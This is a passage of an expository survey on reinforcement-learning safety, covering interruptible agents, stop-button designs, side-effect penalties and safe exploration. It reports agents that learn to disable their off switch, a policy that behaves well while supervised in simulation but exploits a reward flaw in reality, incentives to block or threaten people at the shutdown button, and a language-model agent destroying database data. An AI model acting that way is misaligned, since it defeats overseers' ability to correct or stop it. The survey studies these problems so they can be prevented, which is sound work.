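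Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so they treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a prescribed rule, such as to stop moving. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes optimal for the original task in the limit. Q-learning qualifies because its updates use the highest estimated value among the actions available in the new state, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa, a related method, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower the value of the places where they happen, and the agent learns to avoid those places. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else.

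The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so the agent has to ignore some of them. The probability that it obeys the button approaches 1, but can take very long to get there. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the agent ignores an interruption at step t with probability 1/log t, which is still about 14 per cent after a thousand steps and 7 per cent after a million. People can press the button as often as they like under the theorem, but the share of presses that the agent ignores must shrink toward zero. Holtman instead summarizes the result as requiring interventions to become ever rarer.

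Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a wider range of cases where an agent's action differs from the one its policy chose, for instance because a supervisor steps in or an actuator is faulty. They prove that Q-learning and "Virtual Sarsa", which resembles the repaired version of Sarsa, converge to the policy that would be best if actions were never modified. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call "Empirical Sarsa", takes future modifications into account if it converges. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they adapt to every modification.

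In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can complete the task properly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 in the simulation or 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. They also ran small versions of two gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent can disable an off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes its later moves erratic. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the first experiment.

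| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

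The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaves well in simulation but, in reality, exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring modifications isn't always safer, as the whisky example shows.

These are the policies after 10 million training steps in the first experiment and 100 million in the gridworlds. Even then, some runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between leaving the off switch alone and disabling it, probably because the learning rate was fixed. An agent that will eventually learn to ignore its off switch may do anything to it before then.

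Holtman also considers whether the learning agent's choices converge to those of an agent with perfect knowledge. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proving that they do, but doesn't attempt it because he is interested in what holds from the moment the agent is switched on. To cover this, he proves an adapted form of S1, in which the learning agent always acts like an agent that has the same imperfect model and the current payload permanently built in.

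### What random exploration changes

An agent that always takes the action it considers best, like the factory agent that keeps lobbying, may never discover a better one. Designers often solve this by making the agent occasionally take a random action. Holtman shows that S2 still holds with this addition, as long as the agents being compared use the same sequence of random numbers.

But when the factory agent explores, it picks at random from three actions, one of which is lobbying. If it explores with probability 0.1, it will lobby by chance in one step out of 30 on average, which gives it a 57 per cent chance of lobbying at least once over 25 steps. That chance is the same no matter who controls the terminal, which is all that S2 requires. Exploring safely in the real world is a separate problem, which Holtman describes as largely open.

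### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

The balancing term makes the agent's indifference hard to see without a proof. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets the same behaviour from a simpler construction with two worlds. The agent acts and collects its record in the learning world. The planning world is a model inside the compute core. At each step, the agent works out the best policy in the planning world and takes that policy's action in the learning world.

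Most model-based agents try to make the planning world as accurate as possible. A counterfactual planner uses one that differs from reality in a way its designers chose. For example, its planning world can end after N steps, even though the agent will run indefinitely. Such an agent never starts a project that takes longer than N steps to produce a benefit, so people can predict its actions more easily.

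Holtman implements the stop button by giving the agent an operating mode, either "go" or "stop". When someone presses the button, the mode changes to "stop" and the agent does nothing from then on. The agent also stops if it has run for longer than a set time, or if the reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a ceiling. Holtman treats an expected reward that high as a warning that the agent has become too powerful. The planning world contains the button but not the mode, so if someone presses the button there, the agent in the planning world keeps working.

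Suppose the people at the petrol factory will press the button after step 6, and each step of lobbying delays them by one step. An agent with an accurate planning world expects 120 if it never lobbies and 138 if it lobbies once, so it lobbies. The counterfactual planner expects 25 full steps of petrol production whether or not anyone presses the button. It expects 500 without lobbying and 498 if it lobbies once, so it has no reason to lobby.

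Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which has the reward function, from the agent in the real world, which only carries out the resulting actions. In the planning world, the button stops nothing. Holtman argues that people confuse the two agents when they object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would still realize that the button limits its reward, and remove it.

The version with an input terminal uses the terminal's current payload to score every future step in the planning world. Entering a new payload, even one with enormous rewards, would therefore add nothing to a plan's value, so the agent has no reason to do it. This design behaves exactly like the one with the balancing term, and it doesn't need a record of past terminal signals.

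These constructions are easiest to build into agents with a world model. In theory, a model-free agent could learn to imitate a counterfactual planner if it got a reward for each matching action, but Holtman warns that the training might take too long to be practical. Adding the stop button to a model-free agent is much simpler.

### Finding "I get turned off" in a learned model

Holtman (*Counterfactual Planning*, 2021) revisited these mechanisms in a series of online posts, and the main objection came from the discussion there. An advanced agent's world model might be an enormous network of concepts that keeps changing as the agent learns. To prevent the agent from planning around its own shutdown, designers would apparently have to find the part of this network that represents "I get turned off", and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Even if they deleted that part, the agent might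 relearn the concept. It might also represent shutdown in several unconnected ways, and the designers would have to find them all.

Holtman replied that designers don't have to search the learned part, because they write the outer structure of the planning world by hand. The learning system only supplies a function that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and the agent's action. This function may correctly predict that someone will press the button, but the handwritten part ensures that the agent in the planning world can always act afterwards. This also makes the design more robust than keeping the button secret, since a curious agent would probably discover a secret button eventually. A counterfactual planner can know everything about its button and still have no direct reason to protect itself from it.

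The reply works only if the learned function uses its inputs as intended, and Holtman points out that it may not. Without exploration, the record contains only actions that the agent's own decision rule chose. A function could therefore fit the record perfectly even if it ignored the action in the plan and instead derived the next state from a prediction of what the real compute core will do. In such a model no action makes any difference, so the agent would have no basis for choosing one.

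A mixture would be more dangerous. Suppose the model follows the planned action half the time and the predicted behaviour of the real core the other half. The real core stops when someone presses the button, so if a press came after step 6, the remaining 19 steps would bring 190 instead of 380. The agent would then have a reason to prevent the press.

Random exploration helps to rule out models that ignore the planned action, because the core then takes actions that its usual rule would not have chosen, and these models predict the wrong results. It also helps if the learning system prefers simpler functions when several fit the record equally well. But when an agent without earlier training is first switched on, it has no record that could expose the error.

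Holtman also concedes that an agent will care about the button if its model of the environment is wrong in certain ways. Suppose the learned function predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the factory. The handwritten structure cannot correct this, because an explosion is an event in the environment like any other. With 19 steps left, the agent would expect to lose 380, so it would gain by sacrificing quite a few cars to keep people away from the button. A perfect model would remove this direct reason to block the button, so Holtman concludes that the agent should already have a reasonably accurate model when people switch it on. Even then, it could have an indirect reason, for example if it could gain by threatening people who might press the button.

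### What exactness at switch-on is worth

That concession limits what the guarantee can achieve. The agent gains nothing from a change in the signal itself, and this internal property holds exactly at the first step, even with a random model. But whether the agent leaves the button alone is a fact about the world and depends on how accurate its model is, as does whether a person falls into a river. Holtman expects developers to train the agent in a simulator first and then copy its memory into the real agent, which S2 does not require but the safety of the people around the button does.

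The exact property is still useful because engineers can establish it before they know anything about the factory, by checking the decision rule and the formula that joins the two parts of the model. The proof still applies if they later replace the learning system with a better one. Since Tₜ has no effect on the agent's choices, misleading data about the terminal cannot give the agent a reason to control its signals.

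In one of Holtman's examples, designers may want to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent is very unsure how many cars it will produce. This discourages reckless investments and encourages the agent to gather information, but it also gives the agent a reason to pressure people to become more predictable. S2 exempts only their use of the terminal from this pressure, so the agent still has a reason to influence anything else they do that could affect it. If the pressure becomes incompatible with people's freedom or dignity, Holtman proposes sending a new payload with a different penalty.

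## A vase in the way: penalties for measured damage

An agent that satisfies S2 gains nothing by controlling its terminal, but it may still break objects on the way to its goal. Designers can discourage this by adding a penalty term for damage. The standard example is a vase in the agent's path.

### From the vase to the box puzzle

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. Designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such accident.

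A year later, Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a puzzle people can solve by hand. The agent starts in a small room with a box in its way, which it can push but not pull. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 per step. The hidden performance function subtracts a further 5 if the box gets stuck against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the totals for one version of this puzzle. The shortest route takes five steps and pushes the box down into a corner. The agent sees a total of 50 − 5 = 45, but the designers' hidden score is 35. The detour takes seven steps and pushes the box sideways, where the agent can still push it back. Both totals are then 43. Taking the short route therefore raises the total the agent sees by 2 points and lowers the hidden score by 8.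 Leike and colleagues trained their two learning agents for a million steps each, and both ended up ignoring whether they could still move the box back.

### What a penalty for a broken vase needs

With a penalty term for the vase, the agent's reward is

R′(x, x′) = R(x, x′) − w · B(x, x′).

R is the reward for the task, and B is 1 if the vase breaks between x and x′ and 0 otherwise. The weight w is the penalty for a broken vase. Suppose the short route earns the agent g more points than the detour, and the probability of a breakage under the agent's world model is p on the short route and zero on the detour. Without discounting, the agent takes the detour if p · w is greater than g. With the numbers from the box puzzle, g is 2, so if w is 10, the agent takes the detour whenever p is above 0.2.

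This protects the vase only if someone thought of vases beforehand. The designers also need a sensor and a program that determines from its readings when B is 1. (The agent might tamper with the sensor, which is a separate problem.) In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) automate part of the remaining work. Designers write a condition in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and an algorithm turns it into a monitor that gives rewards while the agent acts. The method still relies on a labelling function to determine how far each basic statement, such as "the vase is broken", is true in each state.

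Once the agent has violated a safety condition, this monitor gives the same penalty for the rest of the run. The total penalty can be very large, but after the agent has broken one vase, a monitor for "no vase ever breaks" gives it no reason to spare a second.

The weight w must also be large enough. A penalty of 10 deters the agent from breaking the vase when the shortcut saves 2 points, but not when it saves 20. But if w is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase carries an expected penalty of one point, and the agent may avoid going near vases at all.

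Finally, a penalty works only if the agent predicts the breakage, and, as in the bridge example, it can't do that if its model leaves out the danger. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider such gaps inevitable in complex real-world settings, whether the model is handwritten or learned.

### Two statements about the same penalty

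With this penalty term, a predicted broken vase counts against an agent's plan, but the vase may still break.

The statement about predictions is an internal property. In a model-based agent with a handwritten decision rule, the rule lowers every plan's score by w times the probability that the model assigns to a breakage. An engineer can confirm this by reading the rule, and it is true as soon as the agent is switched on, even if the model is random. But "broken vase" is only the name of a variable in the model, and nothing in the decision rule ensures that this variable is related to the actual vase.

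Whether the vase stays whole is a fact about the world, and the vase may break even though the penalty works as designed. For example, the earlier box puzzle could have a penalty of 10 for a box in a corner. Pushing the box down will certainly put it there, but an untrained model might give this a probability of only 0.1. The agent then values the short route at 45 − 0.1 × 10 = 44 and the detour at 43, so it pushes the box into the corner.

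S2 still works with a random model because the model of the terminal drops out of the calculation. A penalty term can't work that way, because it is meant to make the agent's choice depend on what the model predicts about the vase.

A Q-learning agent lacks even the internal property when it is first switched on. Its starting Q-table contains nothing about vases, and the penalty changes a value in that table only after the agent has broken a vase.

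### Measuring damage without naming it

Designers could penalize any change to the environment instead of listing vases, sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues considered several ways to do this and found problems with each. An agent that loses reward for every difference from the starting state will also resist changes that people make. An agent that loses reward for having influence might destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

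Later proposals measure what the agent is still able to do. Holtman's factory penalty, which applied when the agent could no longer make electric cars, did this for one goal that the designers had named. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general form that covers many goals at once. At each step, the agent loses β · d, where β is a weight and

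d = (1/N) · Σ f(Vₖ(s′) − Vₖ(s)).

Here s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Vₖ is how well the agent could achieve the k-th of N goals from a given state, and f determines which differences count.

In relative reachability, the goals are all the possible states of the world, and only losses of the ability to reach them count. Suppose a robot can stand on any of four squares in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken. The robot can at first reach all eight states. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the four in which the vase is broken, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. Stepping onto another square doesn't increase d, because the robot can step back (if travel time doesn't count).

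With two vases there are 16 states, and d is 0.5 after one breakage and 0.75 after two. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, is at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability gives it a reason, though in this example each further broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before.

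*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the long list of states with a small set of other reward functions. Designers can even generate these at random. Suppose one rewards putting flowers in the vase and is worth 0.9 to a robot that does nothing, while another rewards standing at the window and is worth 0.8. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average change is d = (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45.

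Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well as losses so that it penalizes the robot for disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves both values at 0, while disabling the switch raises them to 0.9 and 0.8. A measure that counts only losses would give d = 0 for this, whereas attainable utility preservation gives d = 0.85.

The third approach treats side effects as a problem because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), the agent gets a bonus for being able to reach randomly chosen goal states after its current task. If it breaks the vase, it loses the part of the bonus that comes from tasks that require an intact vase. The bonus for each task also depends on how quickly an agent that had done nothing could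 reach the same goal. When each action has only one possible outcome, the bonus for a task depends only on whichever of the two agents would take longer, and the agent has the same incentives as with relative reachability.

### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of baseline can create new problems, which Krakovna and colleagues show with two conveyor belts. One carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, eating the sushi counts as a loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. This doesn't happen if the baseline is a world where the agent has done nothing since the start, because the person eats the sushi there too.

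The other belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The rescued vase therefore counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues prevent this with a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing in that step only. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it.

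None of these measures needs a sensor for broken vases, but the agent has to know what it can still do, and it doesn't know this when it is first switched on. In the 2018 experiments, the agent starts out assuming that it cannot get from any state to any other. In the room with eight states, d is then 1/8 for every action that changes anything, whether the robot takes a step or smashes the vase. The penalty for losing options already applies, but the agent cannot yet tell which actions lose them. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if it did nothing.

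### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested their measures with a Q-learning agent on the sushi belt, the vase belt and the box puzzle. The agent had 10,000 episodes in each world, and acted at random less and less often until it stopped exploring after episode 9,000. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. The simpler measure, which only measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline, led it to push the box into the corner with every baseline. However, the researchers chose β separately for each world and penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score, which designers of a real agent would not have.

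Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds in which the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet that was already moving. An ordinary Q-learning agent did the first three. An agent that used attainable utility preservation with 30 random reward functions, and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, avoided all five. Without the model, the agent still disabled the off switch.

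This happens because the switch takes effect after a delay. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for every step in which the agent is running, with γ at 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it waits one step, it can expect 249, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the real alternative is being switched off and getting nothing. The perfect model solves this by predicting further ahead.

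The 2020 tests of future tasks included a harder puzzle, in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode at the end of training. For the sushi belt, the unwanted act is taking the dish.

| What the agent gets a bonus for | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
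| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle them, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

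### A larger test in SafeLife

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Its levels have billions of possible states, whereas the earlier gridworlds have dozens. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded an agent for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which didn't affect the reward.

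Here the penalty used a single auxiliary reward function, which came from a neural network that compresses the agent's view of the grid into one number. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to provide data for this network. Over the next million steps, it learned how well it could maximize the number from different situations. The penalty applied only during the remaining 3.9 million steps.

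In the easiest building task, the agent with the penalty caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without it. With more green cells, the figure was 63 per cent, and the agent also earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing at random, the figure was 39 per cent, and the agent earned 11 per cent more reward. In the task of removing red cells, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

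A plain penalty for differences from the starting state protected the green cells better in two of the tasks where little changed by itself. But when new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

These reductions are substantial, but they come from agents that had finished training, in levels they had trained on. Turner and colleagues note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) likewise treat safe exploration as a separate problem, because their method removes the incentive to cause damage but doesn't stop an agent from causing damage before it has learned to avoid it.

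### Where the measures fail

Using this baseline means assuming that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for damage that would also occur in the crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent would have no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car.

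The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing from then on. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent leaves it open. A baseline that starts at the beginning of the task gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

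Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prefer the baseline that starts at the beginning. Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done can stop it from undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would keep receiving reward after finishing the task. They consider the problem unsolved.

Many real environments are also chaotic, so a robot that crosses a yard may change the weather weeks later. A heavily weighted penalty then keeps the robot from doing anything, but lowering the weight enough to let it act means the penalty no longer prevents serious damage. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at the highest weights. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can foresee more of the changes they cause. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a measure needs some notion of which changes are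 bad, since slightly different weather doesn't matter but a hurricane does. Supplying that notion is part of the work these measures were meant to save.

The measures also don't specify how large the weight should be for a given level of safety. Overman and Bayati (2026) address this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* by adapting attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and raising the weight after each observed harm. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

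### Learning the dangers from one bit

Gallego, whose totals for the box puzzle appear above, tested whether agents can work out for themselves what to avoid. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, played five of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. Each model received a neutral description of the grid and its rules, and was told to navigate to the target efficiently. It wrote a complete plan, and a program carried out the plan and flagged any dangerous step. The flags gave one bit of information per step, without indicating what was wrong or how bad it was.

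After three attempts, the model read the results and rewrote its own instructions for the next round. Its weights stayed the same, so only these instructions carried over. Gallego ran three rounds in each world and repeated everything with three random seeds.

In the box puzzle, both models had a median result of 43 on both measures in the last round. Claude had correctly worked out that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe. But in one of its three runs, the box still ended up in the corner every time.

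Claude's results are less clear in a gridworld where taking a shortcut loses the agent 30 points if a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Gemini reached the best possible hidden score of 41 in all three runs. The paper's text reports the same figure for Claude, but its results table shows a median of 25, with runs between 17 and 41.

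For comparison, Gallego ran the same procedure without the warnings. Both models then took the short route in the box puzzle, earning 45 visible points and a hidden score of 35. In a boat race where the agent should go clockwise, Claude started correctly but had switched direction by the third round, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. However, these agents read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones, so they were falsely reassured as well as missing information.

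The method also worked in five text-based office tasks. In one, the agent has to update a database and can save time by overwriting its structure, which destroys data. Without warnings, Gemini did this in every attempt of the final round, scoring 48 visible points and 37 hidden points. With warnings, both models took the safe route, which scores 46 on both measures. By the third round, neither model triggered a warning in any of the five tasks.

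When Gallego added false alarms to half of all safe steps in the gridworlds, Claude's hidden scores fell by 15 per cent on average, though by 59 per cent in the world with the supervisor. Gallego didn't test missed dangers but expects them to be worse, because the agent would never learn about them. Someone or something also has to recognize the damage to send the warning, even if nobody has to explain it.

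The agents learned from far fewer mistakes than a typical reinforcement learning agent would need. Gallego lists every round for one series of Claude runs, one in each gridworld. The agents triggered 11 warnings in the 15 attempts of the first round and none in the 30 attempts after that. But every warning came after the dangerous step. In the box puzzle, Claude pushed the box into the corner in two of its first three attempts, and the program put it back each time, which would not be possible with a broken vase.

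## Keeping the vase whole from the first step

An agent that has just started may be unable to predict which moves would break the vase, so it may break it on its first move even if there is a penalty for doing so. To rule this out, someone has to give the agent correct knowledge before it starts.

### Two rooms that look the same

Suppose a robot stands in a doorway and has to turn left or right. In room A, turning left knocks over a vase and turning right is harmless. In room B, it is the other way round. The two rooms look identical to the robot's sensors and it has no experience of either, so it turns left with the same probability q in both. It breaks the vase with probability q in room A and 1 − q in room B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the rooms the risk is one half or more. The best the robot can do is toss a fair coin, which makes the risk exactly one half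 in both.

A better learning method wouldn't help, because the robot has nothing to learn from before its first move. A larger penalty wouldn't help either, because the robot doesn't know which side to apply it to. More exits can raise the risk further. If only one of ten exits spares the vase, there are ten possible rooms, and the robot's chances of choosing correctly in each add up to 1. Its chance is therefore 10 per cent or less in at least one room.

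This argument doesn't apply to S2. S2 requires the agent to make the same choice no matter who controls the terminal, and the agent can do that without knowing who controls it. To protect the vase, however, the robot would have to make different choices in two rooms that it can't tell apart.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving the robot an option that is safe in both rooms. The simplest option is to stand still, but then the parcel never arrives. Someone also has to know that standing still is safe, which it isn't for a car on a highway. The safe option can also be a whole policy, such as taking a slow route through the back door. Someone has to find and test that route first, and the robot will be slow until it learns something better.

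Alternatively, designers can help the robot tell the rooms apart. They could give it a trusted model of the building, which would work if its details are right. Or they could let the robot ask a person, but this takes up the person's time and works only if they know where the vase is.

### Safe at the end or safe all along

Most research on this problem uses the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c and a limit d to the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

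maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

There can also be several costs, each with its own limit.

The best permitted policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a short route is worth 45 points and breaks the vase with probability 0.4, while a detour is worth 43 points and never breaks it. Breaking the vase has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The best permitted policy then takes the short route a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 43.5 points and an expected cost of exactly 0.1.

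A common way to solve such problems is to give the cost a weight λ and adjust it during learning. After each run of the task, or episode, the algorithm adds α(C − d) to λ, where C is the policy's expected cost, d is the limit on that cost, and α is a small step size. In the example, the short route gains 2 points and breaks 0.4 vases on average, so the agent takes it until λ reaches 5. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.03 per episode, and the agent breaks about 67 vases over about 167 episodes before it starts taking the detour.

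An agent can break the limit during training even if its final policy respects it. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, therefore look at violations during training as well as those of the final policy. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. With each of two standard methods for constrained problems, the hand dropped the pen more than 6,600 times on average during training.

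Heavy penalties can also stop an agent from learning its task. Mani and colleagues trained an agent to cross an island without stepping into the water. After early failures, it treated every cell as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers gave it each cell's distance from the nearest water, it learned to cross.

A stricter requirement is that the policy respect the limit in every episode of learning. The limit could also apply at every step, but that can be too strict. For example, a drone can safely use a lot of power for a moment as long as its battery doesn't run out.

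### Starting from a known safe policy

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, keep an agent safe in every episode if it starts with a safe policy. Each step earns a known safety score, and the expected total for the episode must reach a threshold. The starting policy must exceed this threshold by a known margin. Every episode must start in the same state, and there can be only one constraint. The probabilities of the next state must also be a linear function of features that the designers know, although the agent learns the coefficients.

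Before each episode, the algorithm estimates rewards optimistically and safety pessimistically, by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracting a similar amount from their estimated safety. It considers a family of policies that give different weight to safety. If the most cautious policy fails the safety test under the pessimistic estimates, the agent runs the known safe policy for that episode. If the least cautious one passes, the agent runs that. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of weights to find a weight close to the smallest that passes, and the agent runs the corresponding policy. The new data improve the estimates for the next episode.

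With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the threshold. The agent also learns to perform well, because the number of episodes in which it falls back on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. Halving the safety margin quadruples the bound on the number of fallback episodes. In Kitamura and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm never violated the constraint, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem did.

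*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to agents that balance several rewards. It also compares what an agent can achieve with different amounts of prior knowledge.

In the most favourable case, the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below every cost limit, and knows what that policy costs. Before each episode, the algorithm works out a new policy and an upper bound u on its expected cost. If u is above the limit τ, it draws lots between the two policies. With γ now standing for the safe policy's cost, it chooses the safe policy with probability

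ψ = (u − τ)/(u − γ).

This brings the expected cost to at most ψγ + (1 − ψ)u = τ. With high probability, no policy the agent runs violates a constraint, even in the first episode.

The theorem's guarantee of zero violation applies to the expected cost, which is averaged over the algorithm's random choice between the safe policy and the new one, so the robot can still move at random next to the vase. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase at a particular step, and the safe policy has a 2 per cent chance. In the first episode, the algorithm has no information about its new policy, which picks actions at random, so u is 1. It then chooses the safe policy with probability 0.9/0.98, or about 92 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent of cases, the robot follows the new policy.

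The guarantee also can't cover a limit of zero, because the safe policy's cost has to be strictly below the limit and costs can't be negative. Kitamura and colleagues' method has the same restriction when the required safety score is the highest possible, since no policy can exceed it.

If the agent knows the safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy until it has measured the cost well enough. With the numbers above (a million planned episodes and a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails), this can take up to about 25,000 episodes under Li and colleagues' bound. The agent also stays within the limits during this phase.

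If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error, and zero violation is no longer guaranteed. Li and colleagues can then prove only that the total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards. But the constant can be very large. For a room with 100 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a margin of 0.08, the main term in the length of the search is over 60 billion episodes, before constant factors and logarithms. This is the worst case, and an actual agent may need far fewer. Still, the result agrees with the argument about the two rooms that, without prior knowledge, the agent may have to break some vases to learn how to avoid breaking the rest.

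### A cautious driver as a starting point

A starting policy can also come from a simulator or from old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that can switch to such a policy mid-episode.

SOOPER trains a set of neural networks to predict what each action will do, and treats disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. At each step, the learned policy proposes an action. The algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent took this action and then followed the starting policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the starting policy chooses the action.

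Suppose the budget is 0.1 and nothing has broken yet. The learned policy would cut a corner near the vase. The model predicts an expected cost of 0.03, and the algorithm adds 0.05 for uncertainty. The total is 0.08, so the robot goes ahead. If the algorithm added 0.08 instead, the total would be 0.11 and the starting policy would take over. The algorithm checks this before the robot moves, while the starting policy can still keep the expected cost within the budget.

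The learned policy trains inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the starting policy would have to take over. The agent then gets a pessimistic estimate of the reward the starting policy would still collect. This gives it a reason to find routes that are better than the starting policy's and don't trigger the switch. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, which makes the model's predictions more accurate over time.

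Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe under every model the designers initially consider plausible, and that the real dynamics always stay within the range the learned model allows. It also assumes that the effects of small changes in state or action have known bounds, and that random disturbances are normally distributed.

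The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the starting policy had trained on. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limits in all five. They also used it on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five random seeds, SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator, trained on the real car, and ended with about twice the starting policy's reward, staying within the constraint throughout.

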